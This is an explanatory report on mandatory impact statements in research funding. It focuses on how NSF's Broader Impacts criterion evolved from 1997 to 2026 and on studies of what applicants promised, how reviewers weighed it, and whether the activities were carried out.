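# The Track Record of Mandatory Impact Statements in Science Funding

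## What is an impact statement, and why did funders begin to require one?

An impact statement is a required part of a grant application in which researchers say how their proposed work may benefit people outside their field. The benefit may be a medicine, a better-run public service, a trained workforce or a public that understands science better. Public funders in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom began to ask for these statements, in different forms, from the 1990s onwards. Researchers have argued about them ever since, with supporters saying that taxpayers deserve an account of what research is for and critics saying that nobody can honestly describe the uses of a discovery before making it.

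### How a researcher wins a grant

A grant begins with a proposal, which sets out a research question, the methods, the people and the budget. The funder then asks experts in the same field to judge it, a process called peer review. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research across science and engineering, publishes each step of its process. NSF says its staff first check that a proposal follows the rules and may return it without review if it does not. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on the staff, then usually finds at least three outside reviewers, who write separate reports, meet as a panel, or do both. The officer reads their advice and also considers the whole portfolio, including whether a project is risky but promising, whether it builds up a new area, and what NSF already funds. The officer recommends an award or a refusal,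 and a division director normally gives final approval. Top marks from every reviewer do not guarantee an award. Applicants submit 2.3 proposals on average for every award they receive.

Reviewers at NSF only advise on funding. Holbrook and Frodeman, in *Peer review and the ex ante assessment of societal impacts*, contrast this with the European Commission, which funds proposals in the order reviewers rank them until its budget runs out. An NSF programme officer can therefore give weight to an impact statement that the reviewers skimmed, or ignore one that they admired. At the Commission, the reviewers' scores largely determine the outcome.

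A grant of this kind pays for one project. Universities may also receive block funding, a general sum that they divide among their own researchers as they see fit. The UK uses both systems, an arrangement known as "dual support". The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), in *A dangerous economy* (2014), gave an idealised account in which funding councils distribute the money that universities can be trusted to spend themselves, while research councils make strategic investments in public priorities. A body that distributes block funding has no individual proposal to assess, so if it wants to reward benefit to society, it has to look at what a university's research has already done.

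### Judging impact before and after

Ex ante assessment means judging the likely impact of research before it is done, while ex post assessment means judging, with evidence, the impact it has had. Ma (2020), in *Think of impact statements as maps not short stories*, points out that ex post assessors still struggle to attribute a benefit to one of many projects and to deal with the years that pass before a benefit appears, and that ex ante assessors have no evidence of impact.

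Funders have built four main designs on these two ideas. The strictest is a scored criterion, where reviewers give impact its own mark, which counts towards the funding decision. In Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, a proposal needed at least 3 points out of 5 for impact, and impact normally counted as much as scientific excellence. The second design is a plan that applicants must supply but that has little effect on who gets funded. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) would not let a grant start without an acceptable impact plan, but it did not use the plan to rank proposals. The third is a retrospective assessment, where universities submit evidence of past benefits, as they do in the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which guides block funding. The fourth is a set of questions that a programme manager asks. Managers at DARPA, the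 US defence research agency, use the Heilmeier questions, which include "Who cares?" and what difference success would make.

Langfeldt and Scordato (2015), in *Assessing the broader impacts of research*, compared four funders and described the trade-off between "firm" and "soft" approaches. A firm approach, with thresholds and fixed weights, ensures that impact counts, but it assumes that reviewers can separate the impacts of individual projects and compare them in advance. A soft approach leaves room for research with no known use yet, but it relies on the goodwill of reviewers. NSF's approach is on the soft side. Applicants must write a separate section on broader impacts, but reviewers give one overall rating and decide for themselves how much that section matters. Funders in the same country can also differ. The UK council for biology scored the same kind of plan that NERC left unscored,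 and those scores could affect the ranking.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Dates | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilmeier questions | DARPA, United States | Mid-1970s to today | Programme manager's questions |
| Broader Impacts criterion | NSF, United States | 1 October 1997 to today | Required section; reviewers choose its weight |
| Impact criteria in the Framework Programmes | European Commission | Three of five scored criteria from 1998; one of three today | Scored criterion |
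| Pathways to Impact | UK research councils | 2009 to 1 March 2020 | Required plan, usually with little weight |
| REF impact case studies | UK funding bodies | 2014 and 2021 | Retrospective assessment |
| Engagement and Impact Assessment | Australian Research Council | 2018 | Retrospective assessment |
| Broader impact statement | NeurIPS, an AI conference | 2020 | Required statement in a finished paper |

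These schemes borrowed from one another. Australia developed and then abandoned a Research Quality Framework before the UK set up the REF, and Williams traces the idea's move between the two countries. The EU's current programme, Horizon Europe, has kept impact as one of its three criteria for awarding a budget of €95.5 billion, according to ERUA's *International Benchmarks and Case Studies* (2024).

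In September 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) announced that NSF calls for discovery research would no longer need to address later-stage development, which is only part of what NSF counts as a broader impact. In November, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported that the agency had walked back a separate plan to align its grantmaking with a White House budget office proposal. NSF's guidance to applicants still lists two criteria, Intellectual Merit (how far a project could advance knowledge) and Broader Impacts (how far it could benefit society).

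### The case for asking

The main argument for requiring impact statements is accountability for public money. The United States wrote this principle into law in the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, reprinted in the National Academies' *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* (2001). Congress found that waste and inefficiency were undermining public confidence in government. It told each federal agency to submit a strategic plan by 30 September 1997 and to set measurable annual performance goals from fiscal year 1999. An agency that could not sensibly quantify its goals could ask permission to describe success in words, as NSF did.

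The Act placed duties on agencies but did not require applicants to write impact statements. Holbrook, in the encyclopaedia entry *National Science Foundation*, describes the steps that led from the Act to that requirement. In 1995, partly in response to demands for results, NSF adopted a strategic plan that included "knowledge in service to society" among its long-term goals. In 1996 a task force compared the agency's review criteria, which dated from 1981, with the new plan and proposed replacing them with two questions, one about intellectual merit and one about broader impacts. Around 300 scientists, engineers and institutions responded, many of them uneasy about the second question, and NSF adopted both in 1997. The four older criteria already included the "utility or relevance of the research", as NSF (1997) noted when it announced the change, but broader impact now became one of two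 headings under which reviewers had to comment on every proposal.

The accountability argument gives a good reason to measure results somewhere, but a much weaker one for measuring them in each proposal. Congress wanted to know what a whole agency achieved, and an agency can answer by pointing to the few projects that produced benefits. With impact statements, every applicant has to answer for their own project, though many projects will not produce benefits. *Are New Accountability Rules Bad for Science?*, an early article on the Act in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warned that investigators would avoid risk if the weight of accountability fell on them individually, a danger it called "contractualism". Agencies responded at the time by evaluating portfolios.

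In Britain the turning point was the Warry report of 2006. Peter Warry chaired a group that advised the government's director general of science and innovation on how the research councils could greatly increase the economic impact of their spending. According to *The Role of Research Councils in Supporting Innovation* (Warry, 2007), the group recommended that researchers proposing their own projects name the economic benefits that might follow, "(if any)", and that the councils tell reviewers clearly how to score those benefits. The group also wanted experts in "economic importance" to sit on the panels alongside academics, according to *Grant bids face business test* (Rodgers, 2006). The Confederation of British Industry welcomed the plan as a step towards meeting the needs of users.

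The official response was more cautious. In a 2007 memorandum in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Written Evidence*, the research councils insisted that research quality "is, and will remain, the primary determinant" of funding. They also adopted a definition of economic impact broad enough to include benefits to society. The councils thus committed to giving impact more emphasis without letting it displace quality. One obvious way to do both is to require an impact plan but leave it out of the ranking. Funders also faced financial pressure. Reed et al. observe that in many countries research had outgrown the public funds available for it, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 left funding agencies needing more evidence to justify their budgets.

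Another argument for the requirement is that it makes applicants think about who might use the results and how to reach them while there is still time to budget for it. Under NERC's guidance to reviewers, for example, a good plan named the likely users, involved them at suitable stages, and gave timings, staff and costs. Writing such a plan takes much less foresight than forecasting benefits. A soil scientist may not know what a survey will find but still know which farmers' groups and regulators would want to hear about it. Ma also takes this view and recommends that statements focus on pathways to impact rather than short-term outcomes.

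The requirement can also reward researchers who already work with schools, companies, patients or the public and who previously got little credit for it. NSF's *Broader Impacts* guidance counts science education, public engagement and partnerships with industry as outcomes, so applicants need not promise an invention. *Interrogate your reasons for engaging in impact*, by Reed and Chubb, draws on interviews with 51 academics in the UK and Australia between 2011 and 2013. Some felt a deep responsibility to make a difference and regarded impact as inseparable from their research. Others feared that official rewards would weaken that motivation. One philosopher complained that the policy was "distorting things that people were happy to do". The interviews did not measure this effect, which psychologists call motivational crowding.

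### The objection that discovery cannot be forecast

Scientists raised this objection before the first statements were due. Respondents to NSF's 1996 consultation said that nobody could say anything meaningful about the potential usefulness of much basic research. Ten years later Peter Cotgreave, director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, told Rodgers that Faraday, Einstein and Darwin would all have been refused a grant if a "user" of their day had scored the application. NSF concedes in its history of its governing board that grantmakers under close scrutiny can become too cautious and neglect risky work.

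Cotgreave's examples show that immensely useful research can look useless at the start, but not how often reviewers would mistake useful research for useless research, because his list omits work that looked useless and turned out to be so. He was also arguing against a strong version of the policy, in which outsiders score usefulness and the score counts towards the funding decision. Warry's wording, "(if any)", would at least have let a theoretical physicist leave the space blank.

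A related complaint is that reviewers lack the expertise to judge societal impact. Arie Rip, a scholar of science policy, wrote that reviewers of proposals have to become "unwilling futurologists", and that judging relevance takes them outside the subjects they know. Barry Bozeman and Craig Boardman asked why a scientist who studies the genetics of grasses should be a better judge of the social good than the person who mows the grass. Holbrook and Frodeman reply that all grant review judges work that does not yet exist, and that there is little evidence that reviewers predict societal impact worse than scientific merit. The first point seems right, but the second is weaker than it sounds because hardly anyone had checked. Holbrook and Frodeman say that a proper test would need a far larger study than theirs, with access to proposals and reviews that agencies generally keep private.

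### Five tests of a requirement

A requirement to write about impact can work in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep five questions apart.

1. Is the text candid and specific? A candid statement claims no more than the applicant believes. A specific one could not be moved to another proposal without change; text that could be is boilerplate.
2. Does it affect who gets funded? It does if some proposals win or lose that would have fared differently without it.
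3. Do researchers carry out the activities they promised?
4. Does it change what they study? Describing the same project in the words that a funder rewards is relabelling, and does not count.
5. Does society benefit more than it would have done without the requirement?

Passing one test does not depend on passing the one before. Applicants may change their research because they believe impact decides the outcome, even where it hardly does. One psychologist in Reed and Chubb's interviews admitted to doing poor research "because I thought that's what they wanted", though funders consistently gave excellence more weight than impact.

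The third and fifth tests are the hardest to apply, because funders seldom check whether the promised results occurred. Langfeldt and Scordato found that all four agencies they studied collected progress reports, but none regularly used them to monitor individual projects or had set penalties for a lack of early results. None linked the impact claimed in a proposal to the impact of the finished project. The study was small, with one main informant at each agency.

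Interviews and samples of documents are two of the four kinds of available evidence. Interviews are the best way to learn how researchers understand a rule and whether they privately admit to inflation (claiming more than they believe), but they cannot establish how common a practice is. Samples of documents show what applicants wrote and how reviewers responded. For instance, Ma and three colleagues analysed reviewers' comments on impact statements submitted to Science Foundation Ireland. But a document does not show whether its writer was sincere, and what researchers can learn depends heavily on which documents they can get. The first official study of NSF's new criteria sampled funded projects, so it provides little evidence about rejected proposals.

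Surveys can estimate how common an opinion or habit is if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Often there is no reason to think they do. *The Use of Societal Impacts Considerations in Grant Proposal Peer Review* (Holbrook, 2010), for example, describes a survey that used a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach. Only comparisons between schemes, or between the years before and after a rule changed, directly test cause and effect, and even then other differences could usually explain the result. The UK councils dropped Pathways to Impact on 1 March 2020, which might have made a useful natural experiment if the pandemic had not closed most British laboratories the same month.

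## What has NSF's Broader Impacts criterion asked of applicants since 1997?

The Broader Impacts requirements have changed considerably since 1997. At first a sentence was enough, and many applicants didn't write even that. By 2013 NSF expected a plan with qualified people, resources and a way to tell whether it had worked. Congress pushed for several of these changes, and the National Science Board, NSF's governing body, approved the criteria. Since 2025 the Trump administration's priorities have also affected which benefits applicants can safely propose.

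An invented proposal illustrates the differences. A geologist asks NSF for three years of funding to date old landslides in a mountain valley, using isotopes that build up in boulders after they are exposed to cosmic rays. The main result will be a record of when the slopes failed, which the county could also use to decide where to allow new houses.

### From four criteria to two

NSF had revised its criteria several times before 1997. A timeline in the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) lists one criterion in 1951, five in 1967, eleven in 1974 and four in 1981. The four criteria from 1981 were the competence of the researchers, the intrinsic merit of the work, its utility, and its effect on the infrastructure of science. The 1997 reform roughly grouped the first two under Intellectual Merit and the last two under Broader Impacts.

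NSF explained Broader Impacts through a set of questions. *NSF broader impacts criterion*, from CSID, a University of North Texas research centre that studied the rule, reproduces them. Reviewers had to consider how well a project would promote teaching and training, whether it would bring in under-represented groups, whether it would improve facilities and networks, how widely its results would spread, and what society might gain. Only the last question directly concerns what the research is good for. A project could do fairly well on the others without having much effect outside universities.

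In 1998, the geologist could have written, "The project will train a graduate student, and the results may help in assessing landslide hazards." Leaving the sentence out would have carried little risk. According to CSID, many applicants and reviewers initially ignored the criterion or gave it little weight, and some thought it unclear, irrelevant or in conflict with Intellectual Merit.

### Why NSF began returning proposals

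In 1998 and again in 1999, Congress directed NSF to have the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), an independent body that advises on how government runs, examine whether the new criteria were effective. NAPA reported in 2001, and NSF tightened the rule partly in response. From January 2002, applicants had to address each criterion in a separate statement within the one-page project summary and also describe their broader impacts in the body of the proposal.

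NSF then began returning without review any proposal that failed to address both criteria separately. It announced this in a notice to applicants, *Broader Impacts Must Be Addressed in Project Summary and Project Description*, explaining that they routinely addressed Intellectual Merit but that their treatment of Broader Impacts had been "inconsistent". In the notice, NSF also referred applicants to a list of example activities.

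NSF staff could enforce the requirement for a broader impacts statement by checking that each proposal had one. Applicants now had a strong reason to write something, but hardly any more reason than before to make it specific. One vague sentence under the right heading would get a proposal to the reviewers, who could still ignore what it said about broader impacts.

### Congress writes down the benefits

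In May 2010 NSF announced a review of both criteria. According to *NSF and Public Accountability* (2011), it did so because scientists still disagreed about what counted as a broader impact and how to balance it against Intellectual Merit, and because distrust of government and the economic crisis had made accountability more pressing.

According to NSF's later account, a Board task force was still working on the review when Congress passed the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011. Until then, NSF had decided for itself which benefits to encourage. The Act named eight goals: economic competitiveness, a globally competitive workforce in science and engineering, participation by women and under-represented minorities, partnerships between universities and industry, better school science, better undergraduate science, public scientific literacy and national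 security.

The list of eight goals left out health, the environment and public safety. The geologist's landslide record might keep houses off a dangerous slope, but it fits none of the goals very well, while a summer course for local teachers fits easily. The list therefore favoured activities that researchers add to a project over the uses of the research itself. Congress partly corrected this in 2017 by adding the health and welfare of the American public. It also regrouped the education goals, which left seven goals in total.

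The 2017 amendment also changed NSF's instructions for applying the criterion. The U.S. Code's *Broader Impacts Review Criterion* preserves both versions. In 2010 Congress told NSF to apply the criterion "to achieve" the goals, and in 2017 "to identify and demonstrate project support of" them. The newer wording puts more of the burden on the individual project, where the accountability argument is weakest. NSF's *Annual Evaluation and Evidence Plan FY 2025* (2024) cites the amended law but still lists the eight goals from 2010.

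The Act also required NSF to train its staff, reviewers and applicants in the criterion, and to let grantees spend some of their broader-impacts money on evaluating the results. NSF had to require evidence that an applicant's university would support the planned activities. Those activities were to follow "proven strategies and models" where feasible.

### The 2013 revision

The Board published draft criteria in June 2011, after hearing from 5,100 people. The main change was in how reviewers had to judge a broader-impacts plan. AstroBetter's *Revised NSF Merit Review Criteria* (2011), a post on a blog for astronomers, said that only the wording of the criteria had changed, but that was a fair description only of the two headings.

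Under the version that took effect in 2013, Broader Impacts means the potential to benefit society and to contribute to "specific, desired societal outcomes", according to NSF's *Chapter III*, the review chapter of its proposal guide. Reviewers ask the same five questions about both criteria:

1. What is the potential of the project to advance knowledge, and to benefit society?
2. How far do the proposed activities explore creative, original or potentially transformative ideas?
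3. Is the plan well reasoned and well organised, and does it include a way to assess success?
4. How well qualified are the people or institutions to carry it out?
5. Do they have adequate resources?

In the 1997 wording, questions about originality, organisation, qualifications and resources appeared only under Intellectual Merit. Since 2013 they have also applied to Broader Impacts, so a plan to train teachers is judged on the same questions as the research itself. The originality question fits awkwardly with the Act, because Congress wanted researchers to copy outreach that already worked, and a reviewer who takes the question literally may mark them down for doing so.

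NSF did not restrict applicants to the goals in the Act. The University of Utah's guide for applicants, *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities*, describes the outcomes it lists only as examples.

The Board also adopted guiding principles, reproduced in *Merit Review Process* (2015), a set of slides about NSF review. One is that NSF projects should contribute to societal goals "in the aggregate", so some may contribute little on their own. Another is that evaluators should use appropriate metrics and consider how much money a project had for its broader impacts. For example, a geologist who spends $3,000 on outreach should not have to show a change in the county's exam results.

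Richards reported in *Merit Review Under Review* that researchers would have to describe both the impacts they expected and what their previous studies had done towards achieving such impacts. NSF planned a separate text box for each criterion in its online form and revised the proposal section on results from prior NSF support. This reporting on past work is the closest the criterion comes to assessing impacts after the research is done, but it is limited because researchers describe their own results and those who never apply again don't have to report theirs.

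By 2013, the geologist needed to write much more than a sentence. Suppose the proposal includes a two-day workshop each summer for county planners and fifteen teachers. The geologist should say who will run the workshop and what experience they have, budget for it, and explain how the team will find out whether it worked, perhaps by checking whether the county uses the new dates in its next hazard map. The geologist might also promise to recruit two undergraduates from groups under-represented in geology, an aim that NSF had encouraged since 1997 and Congress had now written into law. If an earlier NSF grant had paid for a workshop, the geologist should also report what came of it.

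### Priorities after 2024

The promise to recruit those undergraduates later became risky. In October 2024, the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for Senator Ted Cruz, published a report that flagged 3,483 NSF awards, worth more than $2 billion, as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion or related ideas. The staff found the awards by searching their descriptions for keywords. NSF publishes an abstract for every award, and the abstract normally mentions broader impacts, so a keyword search can flag a project on landslides because of one line about recruiting students.

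On 18 April 2025 NSF issued a statement of priorities that limited how applicants could pursue the goal of expanding participation. NSF could not delete the goal itself because it is in the statute. According to UC Davis' *NSF Update*, all outreach, recruitment and participatory activities now had to be "open and available to all Americans". UC Davis advised its researchers that they could still target programmes by income, geography, type of institution or career stage.

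NSF also terminated more than 1,600 research grants in 2025, nearly half of which studied science and engineering education, according to the American Institute of Physics. The *Comments of the Natural Science Collections Alliance on the Draft NSF Guidance* (2026) notes that NSF's guide already let it end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The total does not show how many researchers lost a grant because of their broader-impacts text. NSF may have ended the education grants because of their research subject, regardless of any outreach they included.

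Even so, these events made it riskier to write a specific statement. An applicant writes it to suit one year's priorities, NSF publishes a version of it, and officials with other priorities may read it before the grant ends. Vague text is safer, although the 2013 questions reward detail.

In 2026 the geologist could date the boulders the same way as in 1998 and keep the workshop, the budget and the check on the hazard map. The undergraduate places would have to be open to everyone, though the team could advertise them at rural colleges near the valley. A prudent applicant would probably open with public safety and the cost of landslide damage, which fit the goals on health, welfare and economic competitiveness.

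### The rule at the end of 2026

In December 2025, after an executive order on grantmaking, NSF postponed the new edition of its proposal guide planned for fiscal year 2026 and kept the 2024 edition in force with amendments. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) lists sixteen revisions, none of which alters Broader Impacts. One revision does affect who reads the statements, because a full proposal now needs only two reviewers, one of whom may be on NSF's staff.

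Later that month, on 17 December (AERA, *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*), the National Science Board published the results of a three-year review. Its *Policy Recommendations* proposed to keep both criteria, refine their definitions and "pursue renaming" Broader Impacts as "Societal Benefits", partly because only about half of the NSF staff who answered a survey found it clear how to assess the criterion. Changing the name may require action by Congress, since the current one appears in the statute. The Board's chair, Victor McCrary, said in NSF's announcement (2025) that everything NSF funds must benefit the American people.

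Nine months later, NSF's leadership took a different position. In September 2026 Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of director, promised that investigator-driven funding would advance science "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". If "ancillary objectives" includes outreach and training, there would be little left to assess under the criterion for that kind of research. Stone also planned a separate portfolio for training scientists and engineers, and other programmes for turning discoveries into products. The two positions are compatible if the agency as a whole delivers the benefits and individual discovery projects need not, but that is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires every applicant to describe such benefits.

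Stone's statement did not repeal the rule. The UC Office of the President's *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026) notes that federal law requires NSF to keep both Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts as the basis for evaluating proposals. NSF released the draft guidance, which is due to replace the proposal guide, in June 2026 and covered merit review in Guide 8. *A Crosswalk Between OMB and NSF Proposed Rules on Grantmaking* (2026) found that Guide 8 retained both criteria under the same names, and that NSF's own summary described it as having "No significant changes".

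The June draft did change the rules surrounding the criterion. It would require an unnamed "NSF leadership official" to approve each funding recommendation, which the existing guide normally leaves to the division or office. The University of California could not tell whether this described the existing step or added a political one. The draft also loosened the definition of "national interest" by dropping the existing guide's link to NSF's statutory mission, as the NSC Alliance noticed. Each award's abstract has to explain how the project serves the national interest, and NSF staff write it, so it works as a second impact statement that the applicant does not control.

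NSF received more than 3,000 comments and issued a revised draft on 28 October. FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) credit the revision with reaffirming the established review process. Under the new draft, recommendations would go to a senior scientist from the programme's leadership, and "national interest" again refers to the statutory mission. Knott's *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (2026) reported that NSF had also dropped its plan to make grants easier to cancel. FASEB was more guarded about that. The draft no longer lists "changes in priorities" as a ground for termination, but it refers to a government-wide regulation that still permits termination on such grounds if the award's terms provide for it.

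Comments on the revised draft closed on 27 November 2026. NSF (2026) aims to issue the final version in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October. For now, applicants must address the 2013 questions and follow the April 2025 limits on how to expand participation.

NSF estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that applicants spend an average of 120 hours on each proposal and submit about 43,000 proposals a year, for a total of 5.16 million hours. NSF does not break down the 120 hours, and nobody knows how much of that time goes to the Broader Impacts section.

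### The evaluation that Congress ordered

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to assess how it applies the criterion across the agency and to recommend improvements. NSF scheduled the work for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. It planned to hold interviews and focus groups with staff, Board members, applicants and reviewers, and to review research on how other funders assess proposals. It wanted to know whether parts of the agency interpret the criterion differently, and how reviewers' opinions of broader impacts influence decisions.

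By February 2024 NSF had a script for the focus groups, *Broader Impacts Protocol for Focus Groups* (2024), in which the moderator tells participants that applicants and reviewers still lack clarity about the criterion despite extra guidance. NSF does not appear to have published the findings, more than a year after the study was scheduled to end. NSF planned to ask people how they understand and apply the criterion, but not to check whether grantees had carried out the activities they promised, so the findings would leave that large question open.

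## What did NSF applicants write, and did reviewers give it weight?

Because NSF keeps proposals and reviews confidential, outsiders can rarely compare what researchers promised with what they did. The most thorough study, *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology* (Watts, George and Levey, 2015), came from inside the agency and followed proposals to that division from submission to project report. Levey was a programme officer there and the other two held fellowships in the division, which gave them access to the files. NSF also paid for the article's publication, though the results were not very favourable to the agency.

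The team sorted broader-impact activities into five kinds that match NSF's 1997 questions: teaching, dissemination, infrastructure, benefits to society, and participation by under-represented groups. For each document, they recorded only whether each kind of activity appeared. A proposal with three teaching projects scored one for teaching, and no proposal could score more than five. Their counts therefore show the range of activities researchers offered, but not the amount or quality.

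The study used two samples. The first was 280 ecosystem science awards made between 2000 and 2010, for which the team compared the full proposal with the public abstract. The second was 316 proposals from all four of the division's programmes over the same years, half funded and half declined. Most of these came from random samples prepared for Committees of Visitors, the outside experts who inspect each NSF division every three years. For the second sample, the team could read the panel's summary of its discussion and, for the 158 funded projects, a later report from the researchers.

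### What the public abstracts leave out

In ecosystem science, 96.4% of full proposals included at least one broader-impact activity, but only 66.4% of abstracts did. All five kinds of activity appeared in 23.6% of the proposals and 1.1% of the abstracts. Reading only the abstracts would therefore underestimate how many applicants followed the rule.

Nadkarni and Stasch (2013), in *How broad are our broader impacts?*, read the abstracts of 296 ecosystem awards from 2000 to 2009 and found a broader-impacts statement in 65% of them. They warned that abstracts might not reflect the full proposals and urged NSF to look at its own files. The 280 proposals that Watts and colleagues read were for these same awards, so the size of the error is known. The 65% figure is accurate for the abstracts but is a poor estimate for the full proposals.

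Other findings from the earlier study are more reliable. Proposals contained about two and a half times as many kinds of activity as abstracts, but in almost the same proportions. Teaching and training made up 37% of the activities in the abstracts. Work with under-represented groups made up 11% in the abstracts and 12.3% in the full proposals. Nadkarni and Stasch also found that university students made up 62% of the intended audiences, managers 5% and policy makers 2%. This distribution is strange for research on ecosystems, which managers and policy makers might use.

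Most of what applicants offered was therefore work that laboratories already did. Training a graduate student is a real benefit, and NSF's rules allowed applicants to count it, but an ecologist with a three-year grant will usually train one whether or not NSF asks about benefits to society.

The problem with abstracts affects two other early studies differently. Roberts (2009), in *Realizing Societal Benefit from Academic Research*, asked whether researchers who claimed their work would be useful also planned to tell anyone who might use it. She took 294 awards from 2006 to 2008, 42 from each of seven parts of NSF. To find researchers who had paid attention to the criterion, she chose only awards whose abstracts used some form of the phrase "broader impact". Of these abstracts, 43% included a claim that the research could help with a practical problem, and 37% included a plan to share results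 with people outside universities or to work with them. Only 14% had both, compared with the roughly 16% expected if the two were unrelated.

Roberts suggested that much of this research was "use-justified" rather than inspired by use. She noted that claiming a benefit is the easiest way to satisfy the criterion because it requires no action. In mathematics and the physical sciences, about a third of the abstracts contained such a claim, and none of those contained a plan to reach users. Biology abstracts made few claims of usefulness, but 52% contained plans to share results. Roberts thought biologists might be playing down medical uses so that NSF would not send them to the National Institutes of Health.

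Her 37% is probably too low, since researchers leave activities out of abstracts. The limited space in abstracts also weakens her main finding. NSF abstracts typically have three to five lines on broader impacts, so a researcher who fills them with a claim about cleaner water has less room to mention a workshop for water companies. Claims and plans could therefore seem unrelated in the abstracts even if they went together in the proposals. Watts and colleagues compared only the overall mix of activities, which doesn't show whether this happened.

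Kamenetzky, in *Opportunities for impact* (2013), compared 360 abstracts of funded projects in biology, engineering, and the mathematical and physical sciences, and found cultural differences between the fields. But fields may also differ in how they write abstracts. Roberts found the phrase "broader impact" in half of the abstracts in geosciences but only a tenth of those in mathematics and physical sciences. Nobody has checked the full proposals of physicists or engineers, as was done for ecologists, so researchers who seem indifferent to society may just write shorter abstracts.

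Researchers still depend on abstracts, according to the literature review in *A Framework to Characterize Broader Impact Activities* (2026). Abstracts are more reliable for some questions than for others. *Evaluating the NSF broader impacts with the Inclusion-Immediacy Criterion* describes 300 nanotechnology grants from 2013 to 2017, of which 109 offered a benefit to marginalised groups. The benefit was intrinsic to the research in only nine of these, while 99 involved bringing women and minorities into science. An abstract may well omit a summer school but is unlikely to omit the subject of the research, so the count of nine is probably close to right.

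### Was it boilerplate?

None of these studies tested directly for repeated wording by comparing proposals. The closest evidence is Nadkarni and Stasch's rating of how specific the statements were. They rated a statement low if its audience was vague ("the public"), medium if it named a type of audience ("at-risk children"), and high if it identified a particular partner, website or venue. They rated 16% high and 58% medium. The remaining quarter or so had text that would fit almost any proposal. One of the more specific statements proposed presenting results at a regional conference of the Oklahoma 4-H Club, a youth organisation. A vaguer version might have said "an agricultural resource group".

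These ratings also come from abstracts, and names are an obvious thing to cut from a short text, so the quarter is better read as an upper limit for ecosystem science than as an estimate. More recent awards were more specific than older ones. Watts and colleagues, who had the full text, reported "huge variation" in novelty, enthusiasm and detail, but didn't say how many proposals were at the poor end.

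They also said that applicants often treated the five kinds of activity as a checklist and promised as many as possible, although NSF had never required all five. Applicants sometimes gave little thought to whether the activities suited the project or whether anyone on the team could carry them out, so a proposal could be specific without being candid.

A shared attitude can also make statements similar. Sarah Tinker Perrault analysed 4,681 abstracts of successful proposals from all fields and found a pervasive "deficit model", in which researchers wrote as though the public mainly lacked knowledge and scientists would supply it. An applicant who thinks this way is likely to propose a lecture or a website, and less likely to ask a community what it needs.

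### What reviewers and staff did with the statements

NAPA's 2001 study, as Roberts reports, examined the reviews of 25 proposals and found that only about a quarter of reviewers discussed broader impacts. After NSF tightened its rule in 2002, few applicants left the section blank, and by 2005 NSF was returning only about 1% of proposals for that reason. Reviewers' interest changed more slowly. The Computing Research Association's *NSF's Broader Impact Criterion* (2010) noted that the criterion had often played a smaller role in review because people understood it less well, and that visiting committees in computer science had complained of inconsistency in 2009.

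In environmental biology, the 158 funded proposals contained 534 activities, or 3.4 kinds per proposal, and the 158 declined ones contained 485, or 3.1 kinds per proposal. Watts and colleagues thought the difference "speaks well" of the review process. Reviewers could have rewarded broader impacts, but the same difference could appear if they ignored them, because a careful applicant is likely to write both a better research plan and a fuller broader-impacts section. Nadkarni and Stasch had warned against confusing these two explanations before anyone had the numbers.

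By contrast, funded proposals contained 16.7% fewer activities meant to benefit society directly than declined ones did, so there is no sign that proposing them improved an applicant's chances. The authors suggest that reviewers found the category ambiguous or unimportant.

The panel summaries mentioned fewer activities of each of the five kinds than the proposals did. Summaries of funded and declined proposals differed little, except that those of funded proposals mentioned dissemination more and benefits to society less. The summaries are brief, and panels may have discussed things that nobody wrote down. But if broader impacts had often decided the outcome, the panels would probably have recorded them more fully.

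In the staff survey from the National Science Board's December 2025 review, 61% of respondents said they gave more weight to Intellectual Merit, 34% weighed the two criteria equally, and 5% gave more weight to Broader Impacts. On a separate question, 96% said it was clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, and 53% said the same of Broader Impacts. The Board's slides give sample sizes of 204 and 232 for the two questions, so the 5% is about ten people.

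NSF lets assessors choose the weights, so the 61% were not breaking a rule. Their answers were also self-reported, and people who know that both criteria are supposed to matter may overstate how much they attend to the less popular one. Even so, the survey and the panel summaries both suggest that Broader Impacts counts at NSF, but usually for less than the science. It probably matters most when proposals are otherwise close.

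### Did researchers keep their promises?

Watts and colleagues compared the proposal for each of the 158 funded projects with its final report or most recent annual one. Researchers had promised 534 activities and reported 506, but separating out one category shows that the resulting 95% success rate is misleading.

| Kind of activity | Promised | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Widening participation by under-represented groups | 82 | 39 |
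| The other four kinds together | 452 | 467 |
| Total | 534 | 506 |

Comparing the total number of promised activities with the total reported can hide broken promises, because unplanned activities offset dropped ones. Suppose one ecologist promises to advise a state agency and never does, while another makes no such promise but advises a different agency. The totals would be one promised and one reported, although the only promise was broken. The authors found many unplanned activities in infrastructure, dissemination and benefits to society, and each could offset a dropped promise in this way.

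Researchers reported nothing for more than half of their promises to work with under-represented groups (47 of 82). Only four projects reported such work without having promised it.

Some researchers may have done the work without reporting it. The authors assume that an unreported activity didn't happen or didn't go well, but they also concede that many gaps in the reports are probably false negatives. Some reports were also annual ones, written before the project ended. But forgetfulness would presumably affect all five kinds of activity, and only one had a large net shortfall. It's more likely, as the authors also think, that researchers meant well and planned badly. For example, a summer field course is a good way to recruit future ecologists, but students who have to earn money over the summer can't attend.

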